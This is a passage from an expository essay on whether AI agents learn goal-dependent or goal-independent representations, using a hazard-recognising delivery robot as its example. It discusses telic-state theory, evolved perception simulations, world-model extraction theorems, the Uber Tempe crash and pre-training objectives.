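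She also argues that the reasons for each claim tend to undermine the other. If a climber's internal states for the same mountain connect to action differently on a clear day and in a storm, those connections can explain why the climber sets off on the clear day and stays at home in the storm. The content of those states could then be just "mountain", with nothing about climbing. But if people perceive climbability directly, as the psychologist James Gibson held, it is unclear why a theory needs internal representations at all.

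Drayson has not ruled out action-oriented representations, since she allows that someone may find a better argument for them. Her criticism is still a reason for caution in interpreting networks. If engineers find a unit that is active whenever the robot brakes for a cable, they can't tell from its connection to the brakes whether it means "cable", "stop" or both.

A stronger case for linking perception to action is that actions can supply missing information. Mandik imagines a creature that has a light sensor on each side and can tell where a lamp is from the difference between the two readings. A creature with only one sensor can do the same by turning the sensor left and right and comparing the readings, provided it keeps track of which way the sensor was pointing, which it can do by keeping a copy of its movement commands.

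Mandik also discusses a device that turns camera images into a pattern of touch on a blind person's back or abdomen. Only users who had controlled the camera themselves came to perceive objects out in front of them. When someone else increased the zoom, one of these users ducked, as if the objects were approaching.

These examples show that a description can depend on the perceiver's actions, but not that it depends on a goal. The creature with one sensor learns where the lamp is, which would be equally useful for approaching the light or fleeing from it.

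### Concepts that serve a goal

There is also a serious case for tying categories to goals. Any two objects are alike in some ways and different in others, so something has to determine which similarities count. Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher from around the seventh century, argued that people group things by the purposes they serve. To a thirsty person, various objects are cups because they can all be used for drinking. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023) develops this idea into a formal theory of how an agent represents its situation. Its example is the concept "fire", which groups things that can provide warmth.

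The theory starts with an experience, a sequence of observations and actions h = o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ. An agent's policy and its environment together determine how probable each experience is. A goal g is a preference between such probability distributions, where A ⪰_g B means that distribution A is at least as good as B for that goal. If A ⪰_g B and B ⪰_g A, the two are equally good, written A ~_g B. The agent's "telic states", from the Greek word for end or purpose, are the groups of equally good distributions:

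S_g = Δ(H) / ~_g,

where Δ(H) is the set of all probability distributions over experiences, and the slash means that the set is divided into groups whose members are equivalent.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, illustrate how categories can depend on a goal with six routes from home to a park. If the walker's only goal is to reach the park, all six routes belong to one telic state. If the walker also wants coffee, the same routes divide into two telic states, one for those that pass a café and one for those that don't.

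The same definition can group a hazardous route with a safe one. Suppose the delivery robot can take route A or B, each with a 95% chance of arriving on time. If punctuality is the only goal, A and B are in the same telic state, even if a cable on route A shocks someone on 1% of the robot's runs. If the goal also requires that nobody is hurt, and shocks and delays are independent, A's chance of success falls to 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94.1%, while B's remains at 95%, so the two routes belong to different states.

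Real agents cannot detect arbitrarily small differences, so the 2025 paper introduces a tolerance ε and treats two distributions as equivalent if their chances of success differ by no more than ε. With ε = 0.02, routes A and B become equivalent again, because they differ by only 0.0095. The representation then omits a rare but serious harm, even though avoiding it is part of the goal. The general definition would also allow a goal that ranks any risk of injury as worse than lateness, so this problem comes from measuring success by a single probability.

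The tolerance can also prevent a clean division into groups. If ε = 0.05, success rates of 90% and 94% are equivalent, and so are 94% and 98%, but 90% and 98% are not.

A more basic difficulty appears when the goal changes. The walker can start distinguishing between the routes because the walker still knows which ones pass the café. If the robot had stored only that A and B were equally punctual, learning that injuries matter would not help it tell them apart. The 2023 paper acknowledges that the theory assumes a given set of observations and actions, and leaves open where they come from. It suggests that goals may shape observations too. Even so, an agent that regroups its experience for a new goal must have kept some details that its old goal didn't need, or else observe again.

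The evidence so far is limited. Amir and colleagues applied the theory to records of rats that smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. One well delivered the water sooner or in larger amounts, and the better well changed from time to time. The researchers described each rat's goal by three weights, one each for larger amounts, shorter delays and the right-hand side, and chose the weights that best fitted the rat's record. The weights for amount and delay were significantly larger than those fitted to simulated rats that chose at random, but the weights for side were not.

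The method uses only the rats' behaviour, so it shows that they preferred more liquid sooner but not how they grouped their experiences internally. The 2025 paper cites findings that the brain's maps of space change with an animal's current goal. These findings are more direct support, but the paper describes its own predictions about the brain as speculative.

The theory's strongest point may be that it is efficient to ignore differences that don't affect the goal. Its defenders can also correctly reply that "dangerous cable" is itself a category that serves the goal of staying safe. But the robot would need to have that goal, and a way to tell that the cable affects its safety, before it first encountered the cable.

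### An agent with room for labels

In *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019) directly compared simulated agents with and without intermediate categories. They gave the agents 27 objects, one for each combination of three masses, three sizes and three electric charges. The agents received only an arbitrary number from 1 to 27 for each object, so they couldn't generalise from its appearance.

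An agent could perform six experiments on an object, two for each property. For example, the results of hanging the object from a spring and of hitting it both depended on its mass. Each experiment had three possible outcomes, and the agent earned a reward for predicting the outcome correctly. A "boredom" rule stopped it from repeating predictions it had already mastered.

The agents used projective simulation, a learning method in which an agent makes a decision by moving at random through a network of connected items. The probability of moving from item i to item j is

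P(j | i) = h_ij / Σ_k h_ik,

where h_ij is the strength of the connection and the sum runs over every item connected to i. All strengths begin at 1, and a reward strengthens the connections that the agent used. If three connections start at 1, each has a probability of one third. If rewards raise one of them to 8, its probability becomes 8/10.

The simpler agents connected objects directly to predictions. The others had a middle layer of nine labels, and every decision had to pass through one of them. The labels had no meaning at first, but training tended to make each one stand for a value such as "heavy". Using only the connections in 20 trained agents, the researchers could work out that the objects had about three hidden properties (3.00 ± 0.32).

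For the crucial test, Ried and colleagues left one combination of object and experiment out of training. Two-layer agents predicted its outcome correctly one third of the time, no better than chance, because their connections for that combination had never changed. Three-layer agents were right 69% of the time, though the spread was large (±25 percentage points).

The advantage comes from sharing labels across objects and experiments. Suppose an agent has hit object 14 but never hung it from a spring. It has learned to connect object 14 with the label "heavy" from hitting it, and to connect "heavy" with a high reading on the spring from other objects. Together, these connections give the right prediction. In an ideal network, 81 connections from objects to labels and 18 from labels to predictions replace 162 separate memories, one for each combination of object and experiment.

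The labels had drawbacks. Two-layer agents learned the trained combinations within about 10,000 rounds, while the researchers gave the three-layer agents five million. The researchers also set the number of labels to nine, the same as the number of values to be discovered. Preliminary tests suggested that having fewer labels seriously hindered learning, while having more slowed it slightly.

Ried and colleagues point out that neural networks often generalise well without any easily identifiable concepts, and they do not claim that abstract categories are necessary for generalisation. Their two-layer agents could not share information between objects, so they were bound to fail this test. The experiment shows that this kind of generalisation takes more than a table of rewarded responses, and that intermediate categories can be enough.

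The test also involved a new question about a familiar object. If the agent met a 28th object, its connections from that object to all nine labels would be equally strong, so its first prediction would be a guess. Similarly, a robot that had learned "conducts electricity" as a category could draw many conclusions about a cable once it had put the cable in that category, but having the category wouldn't be enough for it to recognize that the cable belonged there.

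### Information that the sensors no longer show

*The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) describes another simulation, in which agents had to sort objects by moving to see them better, a type of task called active categorical perception. In a world 20 squares wide and 20 high, an agent on the bottom row had to catch small falling blocks, two squares wide, and avoid large ones, four squares wide. The blocks fell diagonally, so the agent also had to predict where they would land.

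The agent had four upward-pointing sensors, with a two-square gap in the middle. Only three of the eight patterns the sensors could produce clearly showed whether a block was large or small, so the agent had to move, remember its readings and compare them. Its controller was a small network that evolved over thousands of generations, with more successful networks producing more offspring.

Marstaller and colleagues wanted to distinguish representation from simply passing on what the sensors show. A camera's memory matches the scene in front of it, but only because it copies the input. They therefore measured

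R = H(E : M | S),

the conditional mutual information between the environment E and the internal state M, given the sensor state S. Hyeon and colleagues used the same kind of quantity for their action gap.

Suppose large and small blocks are equally likely and the sensors currently show nothing, so the uncertainty about the size is 1 bit. If the network retains the size from an earlier reading, M removes all of that uncertainty and R is 1 bit. If M only copies the blank sensors, R is 0.

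Marstaller and colleagues found that R increased as the agents evolved, and that individual agents built up representations during their lifetimes. This supports the view that a demanding task can produce internal categories even when the designers don't build any in. R can also be calculated separately for each feature, such as a block's size or direction.

But R does not measure independence from a goal. The researchers examined only features relevant to catching or avoiding blocks, and they acknowledge choosing them according to their own idea of what mattered. R also leaves out anything the sensors currently show. If a cable is in full view and the robot's internal state depends only on the current image, R is zero, however well the robot represents the cable. R becomes positive if the robot drives past and remembers where the cable was.

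An agent can also have both categories that depend on a goal and categories that do not. *Neural representation in active inference* (Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues, 2023) argues that brains learn models mainly in order to act, and that some of these models gradually became "detached", so that animals could think about things that were not present. The paper describes a simulated rodent that earns rewards by visiting the three corridors of a maze in the order centre, left, centre, right. One level of its model learns a map of the places in the maze, and a higher level learns a map of the stages of the task.

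The centre corridor appears once in the map of places but twice in the map of the task, because the rodent has to go left after one visit and right after the other. Only the map of places shows that both visits are to the same corridor. When the researchers cut the communication between the levels, the rodent made mistakes choosing where to go from the centre, which depends on the distinction in the map of the task. If the reward rule changes, the map of places is still correct. Pezzulo and colleagues report that the same model can master tasks in which the rule sometimes switches.

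### When a category hides a person

Categories that can inform many actions can also cause an agent to ignore what its sensors detect. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

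The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then alternated between the two, and later classified her as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

The software's prediction of her path depended on how it classified her. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would usually travel along its lane, and it treated an object classified as "other" as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

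A system that discards an object's earlier positions when the object's label changes can mispredict where the object will go. Suppose a person crossing a road is 0, 1.4 and 2.8 metres from the kerb at one-second intervals. A system that uses all three positions calculates a speed of 1.4 metres per second and predicts that the person will be 7 metres from the kerb three seconds later, perhaps directly in front of the car. If a new label makes the system discard the first two positions, it can't calculate a speed from the one that remains. If it then assumes that the person is standing still, it predicts 2.8 metres, which may be safely to one side of the car.

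In Tempe, the software determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before it happened. A built-in delay, intended to prevent unnecessary emergency braking, then held back the car's response for another second. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures. The categories were therefore one of several failures. But the sensors had detected something moving across the road, and a simpler system that tracked it without classifying it might have predicted the danger earlier.

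After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed. Many driving systems now also estimate occupancy by dividing the space around the car into small cells and predicting which are filled, whatever is filling them. Some also predict how the filled cells will move. A fallen mattress or an overturned trailer can then count as an obstacle even if the system has no category for it.

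"Occupied" is itself a very broad category that doesn't depend on recognising the object. It suits a car because hitting almost anything solid is bad. It is less suitable for the delivery robot's cable. If the cells are 10 centimetres high and the cable is 1 centimetre thick, the system may treat the cable as part of the floor. Smaller cells might reveal the cable but would not distinguish a live cable from a piece of rope.

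## Whether having many goals produces goal-independent representations

A robot that only has to avoid collisions gains nothing from distinguishing a live cable from a piece of rope, but the distinction would become useful if it also had to tidy away ropes and report electrical faults. A varied set of goals might therefore produce representations that no single goal would, even if nobody designed them in. Researchers have studied this idea using simulated evolution and theorems about agents that can pursue many goals.

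### Perception tuned to payoff

In his interface theory of perception, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection favours perception tuned to fitness, an animal's success in surviving and reproducing, over perception tuned to the world. Perception can evolve only by affecting fitness, so an animal gains nothing by distinguishing two states of the world that affect its fitness equally. Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop, where two files in the same folder may be stored far apart on the disk, but showing their true locations would only distract the user.

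*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the theory with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs do badly in water that is too salty or not salty enough, so a pool that is fresher than ideal can be exactly as good as one that is saltier. A frog tuned to payoff senses whether the salinity is good or bad but not whether it is high or low, so it perceives these two pools as the same.

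Hoffman and his colleagues supported the theory with simulations in which perception evolved over many generations. Perception tuned to payoff consistently took over, while perception that preserved the true order of things nearly died out. They later added mathematical proofs, the best known of which is the fitness-beats-truth theorem. It compares two ways of using an ambiguous percept. The "truth" strategy finds the most probable state of the world and acts on that state's payoff. The "fitness" strategy averages the payoff over every state the percept could indicate.

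Suppose a red percept means a payoff of 5 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4, while green always means 8. The truth strategy values red at 5 and chooses green. The fitness strategy values red at 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 and chooses red, which earns more on average. But this comparison takes the payoffs as given. Berke and colleagues object that the proofs share the main weakness of the simulations, which is that they used only one payoff function at a time.

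### One percept for many payoffs

The same frog also has to eat, and the most nutritious fly larvae may live in fresh water. If very fresh and very salty pools look equally bad to the frog, its perception can't help it find food. Hoffman and a co-author acknowledged in 2012 that an animal may have several payoff functions. They saw no principled reason why this would make perception accurate, but left the question open.

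A small calculation helps show why having many goals might produce goal-independent representations. In this example, 11 pools are numbered from freshest to saltiest, and each frog has only two percepts. The payoffs for egg-laying follow an example from Berke and colleagues: 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2, 0. The payoff for food falls steadily from 20 in pool 1 to 0 in pool 11, and the payoff for a third goal rises steadily from 0 to 20. One frog distinguishes the middle pools (4 to 8) from the pools at both ends. Another distinguishes low pools (1 to 5) from high ones (6 to 11). The table shows the average payoff of the pools that produce each percept.

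| Goal | First frog: middle | First frog: ends | Second frog: low | Second frog: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | 17.6 | 4.0 | 9.2 | 11.0 |
| Food | 10.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 5.0 |
| Third goal | 10.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 |

If each frog always picks the better of its two percepts, the first earns 17.6 from egg-laying and the second earns 11. When food matters as much as egg-laying, the first frog's average is still slightly higher, at 13.8 to 13.5. Over all three goals, the second frog averages 14.0 and the first averages 12.5.

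Berke and colleagues tested the idea with simulated evolution. Their agents chose among 11 ordered resources and saw each one as either red or green. A perceptual strategy assigned a colour to each resource, so there were 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible strategies. The researchers called a strategy veridical, or true to the world, if it preserved the order, with all the red resources on one side and all the green ones on the other. Only about 1% of the strategies are veridical.

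Each simulation began with 1,000 agents that had random strategies. In each of 100 rounds, an agent faced between 2 and 11 resources and knew which payoff function applied. It worked out whether red or green resources had the higher expected payoff and took one of that colour. Agents then produced offspring in proportion to their total payoff. The offspring copied their parent's strategy, except that each of the 11 colours had a 0.1% chance of switching. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each of nine conditions, ranging from one payoff function to 2,000. They excluded functions that only rise or only fall, because perception tuned to these preserves the order automatically.

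An order-preserving strategy ended up as the most common in 8% of simulations with one payoff function, 12% with five, a majority with 200 and 97% with 2,000. Most of the one-function cases look accidental, because the payoff was higher at one end of the scale, so separating good resources from bad ones also separated high from low. With 2,000 functions, 82% of all agents in the final generation had divided the resources as evenly as possible, into groups of five and six.

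In the simulations that needed 200 goals, Berke and colleagues drew the payoff functions at random, so many of them were similar. Two goals can be enough if they are sufficiently different. In a second set of simulations, they used only two payoff functions and varied how much the curves overlapped, running 100 simulations of 500 generations at each level of overlap. Order-preserving strategies won about 10% of simulations when the curves were almost identical, 91% when the overlap was about one half, and all of them when it was about one tenth.

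The winning strategies are goal-independent in the sense that they track the order of the resources whatever the current goal is. They are also crude, since a frog with the most common type of strategy would see pools 7 and 11 as the same, although in the example one is nearly ideal for its eggs and the other is useless.

### When perception can change with the goal

The result depends on the assumption that percepts stay fixed when the goal changes. Under it, an agent could prefer red resources for one goal and green ones for another, but it could not change which resources looked red. Without this restriction, a frog could perceive "middle" and "ends" when laying eggs and "low" and "high" at other times. In the example, it would earn 17.6, 16 and 15, an average of 16.2, which is higher than the average of either of the other frogs.

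Berke and colleagues defend the assumption that goals can't alter percepts by pointing to visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. Some experiments had seemed to show that a person's state changes what they see, for instance that wearing a heavy backpack makes a hill look steeper. But that effect vanished when the experimenters gave people another reason for wearing the backpack. Berke and colleagues accept that the wider question is controversial, and they claim only that perception will be accurate if goals can't alter percepts.

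Whether an artificial agent with many goals forms goal-independent representations depends on its design. If a network receives its goal together with the camera image, training can mix the two from the first layer onwards, and the network can represent the same corridor differently for each delivery. In the theory of telic states, such goal-dependent representation is normal. This dependence may also explain why the agent in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* had a narrow focus despite its many goals. If an encoder processes the image before the goal is added, the encoder's output for a given image doesn't change with the goal, as the simulations require.

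Defenders of interface theory can also reply that two percepts are very few. Berke and colleagues concede that a system with more perceptual dimensions than tasks could devote a separate dimension to each task. A network with hundreds of units and three tasks might have enough units to do this. Berke and colleagues also allow that interface theory may be right about animals with few goals, such as a dung beetle that cares only about its ball of dung. A robot that only delivers parcels also has few goals, so the theory may be right about it too.

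The simulations also assume that neighbouring resources have similar payoffs. If payoffs varied sharply from one resource to the next, Berke and colleagues would expect no perceptual strategy to have an advantage. This assumption matters especially for hazards, because a live cable that can kill may look exactly like a harmless disconnected one.

### Extracting a world model from a policy

Richens and colleagues base their theorem about world models on what an agent can do, and assume nothing about its percepts or the rest of its internal workings. The agent receives a goal as an input and follows a deterministic policy. Its environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent fully observes the state. The transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other.

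A goal in this theory is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A composite goal offers a choice of sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest one. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by carrying out a series of repair steps or by finding an engineer. The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent could achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to a maximum depth n.

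Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and let P̂ be the estimate that someone can extract from the policy. For any n greater than 1, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The extraction works by giving the agent composite goals and observing its first action. Suppose an engineer wants to know how often a robot's wheels slip on a certain ramp. The engineer gives the robot a goal it can achieve either by turning left first and then slipping at most k times in ten attempts, or by turning right first and then slipping more than k times. The first turn shows which outcome the policy favours.

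The probability of slipping at most twice in ten attempts is about 47%, so with k = 2 the best policy turns right. The probability of slipping at most three times is about 73%, so with k = 3 it turns left. The switch at k = 3 gives an estimate of 3/10, or 0.3. The engineer can get this estimate without looking inside the network or watching the robot use the ramp.

Each attempt requires two sub-goals, one for getting to the ramp and one for what happens there, and the first turn adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. At that depth, the formula guarantees that the estimate for a perfect agent is within 0.14 of the truth. With 100 attempts, or depth 201, the guaranteed error is at most 0.044. Longer goals can also make up for a lot of failure, since at depth 201 the estimate would be within 0.063 even for an agent with a failure rate of one half.

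For goals of depth one, the formula would divide by zero, so it gives no guarantee. Richens and colleagues also prove that no other method could do better when an agent only has goals it must achieve in the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If every action has the same chance of causing a slip, all of them are equally good choices whether that chance is 1% or 99%, so the chance can't be inferred from what the agent chooses.

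The kind of goals matters, not just their number. A robot with thousands of delivery addresses can pursue thousands of goals, but perhaps none depends on exactly how often its wheels slip. The proof requires only a fairly small set of goals, provided they are the either-or kind that the engineer used. Richens and colleagues suspect that many other sets would also work. The theorem gives no guarantee for a robot with a single built-in task, since nobody can give it a different goal and see what it does.

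They also tried a simplified version of the extraction method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth up to 600, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.155 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps and 0.031 for those that had learned from 10,000. The method worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But these agents already planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the extraction can work in practice but doesn't show whether agents trained without such a model acquire one.

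### What the internal state has to keep

An extracted model combines the policy's responses to many goals. The network might compute the slip probability only when a goal depends on it, so the robot's internal state may not contain that probability during an ordinary delivery. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the agent has a goal-independent representation. Richens and colleagues claim only that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it.

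A more recent result comes closer to showing what the internal state must contain. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers agents that see only part of their surroundings, as a robot with a camera does. The agents may also choose actions at random, and they need to do well only on average across goals. Each agent forms its memory from its history alone, before the goal comes in. This corresponds to the fixed percepts of the evolved agents.

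The goals are bets on whether a certain observation will follow a certain series of actions. Suppose a robot reaches two identical-looking corridors by different routes. Driving on leads to an open door with probability 0.9 in the first corridor and 0.1 in the second. If the robot's memory is the same in both, it has to bet the same way in both, and its average success rate can't exceed 50%. If its memory distinguished them, it could reach 90%. An agent that does well on such bets must therefore distinguish the two corridors in its memory, even while pursuing a goal for which the door doesn't matter.

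Nayebi also states that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. If two agents do nearly perfectly on the same bets and keep no unnecessary distinctions, they will divide up their histories in the same way, determined only by the bets. Adding goals makes an agent's memory richer, but what it stores still depends on its goals.

Even when goals test an event, the agent may not need to represent how likely that event is. A bet at even odds depends only on whether an event is more likely than not. If the chance of an electric shock is 1% in one corridor and 40% in another, the best bet in both is that no shock will occur, so a perfect bettor doesn't need to distinguish them. Nayebi addresses this by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. If the lottery wins 20% of the time, the agent should choose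 the lottery in the first corridor and bet on a shock in the second.

### Changing the surroundings instead of the goal

An agent can also acquire a broad model while pursuing one goal, if its surroundings vary enough. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes the surroundings as variables that influence one another. A shift in the surroundings acts directly on a variable, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. The agent knows what has changed and has to choose well without further training.

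Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent chooses optimally under all such shifts and random mixtures of them, its policy almost always determines a complete causal model of everything that affects its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, the model is slightly inaccurate.

The method again relies on finding the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose corridor A is worth 10 to a robot when dry and 2 when wet, while corridor B is always worth 5. The robot can't see the floor in advance, and A is normally wet 25% of the time. Someone floods A with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone, so the probability that A is wet becomes p + (1 − p) × 0.25. An ideal robot switches to B when p passes 0.5, because at that point A is wet 62.5% of the time and worth 5 on average, the same as B. An observer who knows what the corridors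 are worth can work backwards from the switch to the original 25%.

Such a model would serve other goals too, but the guarantee covers only variables that matter for the original utility. In one of the proof's examples, the agent must learn about the five of six variables that are relevant to its utility, but need not learn about the sixth. Similarly, a robot whose utility depends only on parcels can be perfectly robust without modelling shocks to passers-by. The proof also assumes that the agent's choices don't affect the variables that determine its utility. This excludes most robot control, although Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove the restriction.

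Richens and colleagues base on this causal result their claim that an agent needs to know more to handle new surroundings than to handle new goals. Suppose a warning lamp lights up whenever a cable is live. A robot can learn that the two go together without learning which causes the other, and this is enough for planning as long as nobody interferes. If someone removes the lamp, the robot needs to know that the cable is still live.

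### A kind of object outside the model

An exposed cable is a different test because the robot may have no state or variable for it. The model extracted from a policy has one probability for each combination of state, action and next state, so 20 states and 5 actions give 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. Adding a state for "cable ahead" raises the total to 21 × 5 × 21 = 2,205. The original 2,000 don't determine the 205 new ones, which include everything the robot would need to know about the cable, such as what happens if it drives forward.

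If the states are all the images a camera could produce, they include corridors with cables, so the cable isn't a new state. The theorem then applies only to agents that are already competent at goals involving those images, which assumes the ability in question. The causal theorem has the same problem, because an agent can be robust to shifts in cables only if cables are among the variables. Richens and Everitt note that changing the set of variables doesn't naturally count as one of their shifts.

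The theorem about goals also requires that every state be reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible harm, such as a robot burning out its motor or a passer-by dying. Its error bound is weak for rare events. Suppose a loose floor panel tips a robot over once in 1,000 crossings, and a caretaker always sets it upright again. For an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals up to depth 201, the bound allows an error of about 0.0033. This is more than three times the true probability, so a model in which the panel never tips the robot over would satisfy the bound.

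Under the theorems' conditions, an agent that reliably copes with live cables in many different circumstances must have learned what live cables do. So if engineers have good evidence that a robot hasn't learned this, they should not expect it to cope reliably. But they can't infer that a robot will be ready for something its goals never involved just because it has many goals.

More goals could still help by leading the robot to track features that happen to distinguish a cable, such as its height or whether it conducts electricity. But they may not, and the example of the two frogs suggests that a representation shaped by one goal can sometimes do better. If the frogs found a twelfth pool, much saltier than any they evolved with, the frog tuned to egg-laying might class it with the pools at the ends and rightly avoid it. The frog with the order-preserving percept might class it as high,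 together with pool 7, and lay its eggs there. If the new pool instead had ideal salinity but contained an unfamiliar poison, neither frog would detect the poison, however many goals had shaped its sense of salt.

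## Representations learned without a reward

The frogs' sense of salt evolved because it benefited them, but animals also learn things that bring them no benefit at the time. The psychologist Edward Tolman reviewed experiments in which rats explored a maze that contained no food. Until food was added, their behaviour did not show what they had learned. When the experimenters added it, the rats improved abruptly and soon did nearly as well as rats that had found food there from the start. Psychologists call this latent learning.

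The evidence that rats learn about a maze before there is food comes from comparing them with a control group. Suppose rats that are new to the maze need ten days of food to learn the route, while rats that have already explored it without food need one. The explorers must have learned something useful before the food arrived. Their improvement alone would be weak evidence of this, because rats might learn quickly once there is food.

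*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) sets out a two-part test for this kind of learning in artificial agents. The agent must acquire some knowledge or skill without the reward that later makes it useful, then use it once the reward depends on it. Fast learning after the reward appears counts only if a matched agent without the earlier experience learns more slowly.

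The delivery robot could be tested for latent learning even if it earned rewards for parcels throughout, as long as those rewards didn't depend on cables. Engineers could run two identical robots for a month, one in a building with cables on the floor and one in a building without, and then start penalising both for touching cables. If the robot that had seen cables learned to avoid them after five contacts and the other needed fifty, the difference would be due to latent learning.

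Meinert and colleagues surveyed existing methods and found the strongest evidence in two-stage experiments, in which researchers introduce a reward after a reward-free phase. They found no agent that had passed the test within one continuous life without being told when the reward changed. An agent gets no such notice of a hazard, and its first penalty may be the accident itself.

### What takes the place of reward

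An agent that learns without reward still needs a training objective. One option is to minimise an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which favours features that cover many pixels. In masked reconstruction, the network receives only part of the image or of its features and predicts the rest.

Contrastive training instead teaches the encoder to recognise two views of the same thing. The views may be two altered copies of one image, or two nearby frames of a video. If z and z⁺ are the representations of a matching pair, z₁, z₂ and so on are those of unrelated images, and s measures similarity, the usual loss is

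L = −log[ exp(s(z, z⁺)) / (exp(s(z, z⁺)) + Σ exp(s(z, zᵢ))) ].

With one matching image and three unrelated ones, an encoder that gives all four the same similarity score has a loss of log 4, or 1.39. If the matching image scores 4 and the others score 1, the loss falls to 0.14. Training therefore favors any feature that distinguishes one image from another and survives the alterations. If the layout of walls and doors already identifies each corridor, representing a cable as well lowers the loss very little. If the alterations include random brightness changes, training tends to make the encoder less sensitive to brightness.

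A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the representation of the next image from that of the current one, without reconstructing any pixels. This would be trivial if the encoder gave every image the same representation, so designers add a penalty for too little variation. JEPA training favours features that change predictably. Its designers intended this because an agent has little use for details such as the exact movement of every leaf.

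### Evidence from unfamiliar games and objects

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared pre-training objectives under equal conditions. They trained the same type of image network with each objective, on 10 million steps of play from 50 Atari games. They then froze each network and trained new upper layers for one game at a time, either on 50,000 frames of expert play or through 50,000 steps of the agent's own play. The test games were the original 50, ten new games of similar kinds, and five with entirely different tasks, such as stacking coloured tiles.

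Objectives that used only images or video beat a frozen random network in all three groups of games, and video worked better than single images. Objectives that also used the player's actions helped more in the original and similar games, but this advantage disappeared in the five most different games. Objectives that used rewards as well did best in the original games but fell behind the video-based and action-based ones in the new games.

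The networks also seem to have responded to different parts of the image. Activity maps showed that networks trained on actions or rewards concentrated on the player's ship in both Space Invaders and Assault, an unfamiliar shooting game, while a network trained on video did not. Concentrating on the ship is useful in another shooting game but much less so in a game where the player has to avoid trails.

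Kim and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on each game, which gives this experiment a control group like the one for the rats. The frozen video-trained networks did slightly better than those trained from scratch, so they had learned something useful in advance. By Meinert and colleagues' definition, even the reward-trained networks were reward-independent in the 15 new games, since no reward from those games had shaped them. So the comparison in the new games is between learning from other tasks' rewards and learning without rewards.

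The evidence about very different tasks comes from only five games. The agents also practised each new game before the test, so the results show how well a representation supports learning but not whether an agent notices something new at first sight. The researchers converted the images to grey before training, as is usual, so in the game of coloured tiles no objective could have preserved a difference between colours of equal brightness.

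An earlier robot study, *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022), looked more directly at new objects. The researchers trained 240 encoders, mostly by reconstruction, to compress each image of a robot finger and a cube into ten numbers. They then trained 11,520 policies that used these encoders without changing them. The policies learned in simulation to reach cubes of four colours or push them to a target. The researchers tested the policies with other colours, with a sphere and on a real robot.

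The researchers tested whether an encoder's performance on a proxy task could predict how well policies using it would generalise. They trained a small network to read facts such as the cube's position from the encoder's output, then measured its errors on images with unfamiliar colours. These errors reliably predicted which policies would generalise, and training the network took about a thousandth of the computing needed to train a policy to reach the cube. The encoder's ordinary reconstruction error was also informative when the colours were new only to the policy, but in simulation it stopped being useful when they were new to the encoder too.

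Many policies were robust. When a sphere in a familiar colour replaced the cube, the policies reached it with an average success score of 95%, although no encoder had seen a sphere before. The researchers also used the proxy task to pick 50 policies, which they tested on the real robot with green and blue cubes. About 80% of these brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube.

The study didn't include encoders trained by reward, so it can't show that reward-free training is better. It does show that engineers can test an encoder before training a policy on it, if they have labelled images of the kind of change they expect. Its success measure is worrying for hazard recognition, because the policies succeeded with the sphere by treating it like a cube and touching it. A delivery robot that generalised this well might treat an exposed cable like any other object on the floor.

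### A feature that prediction leaves out

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) describes a world in which predictive training should fail. Each image is 12 × 12 pixels, with a background of moving waves that follow a fixed pattern. A 3 × 3 patch in one corner is either on or off. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the patch, and nothing else in the image affects the reward. But the agent can't influence the patch, whose state at each step is as random as a coin flip.

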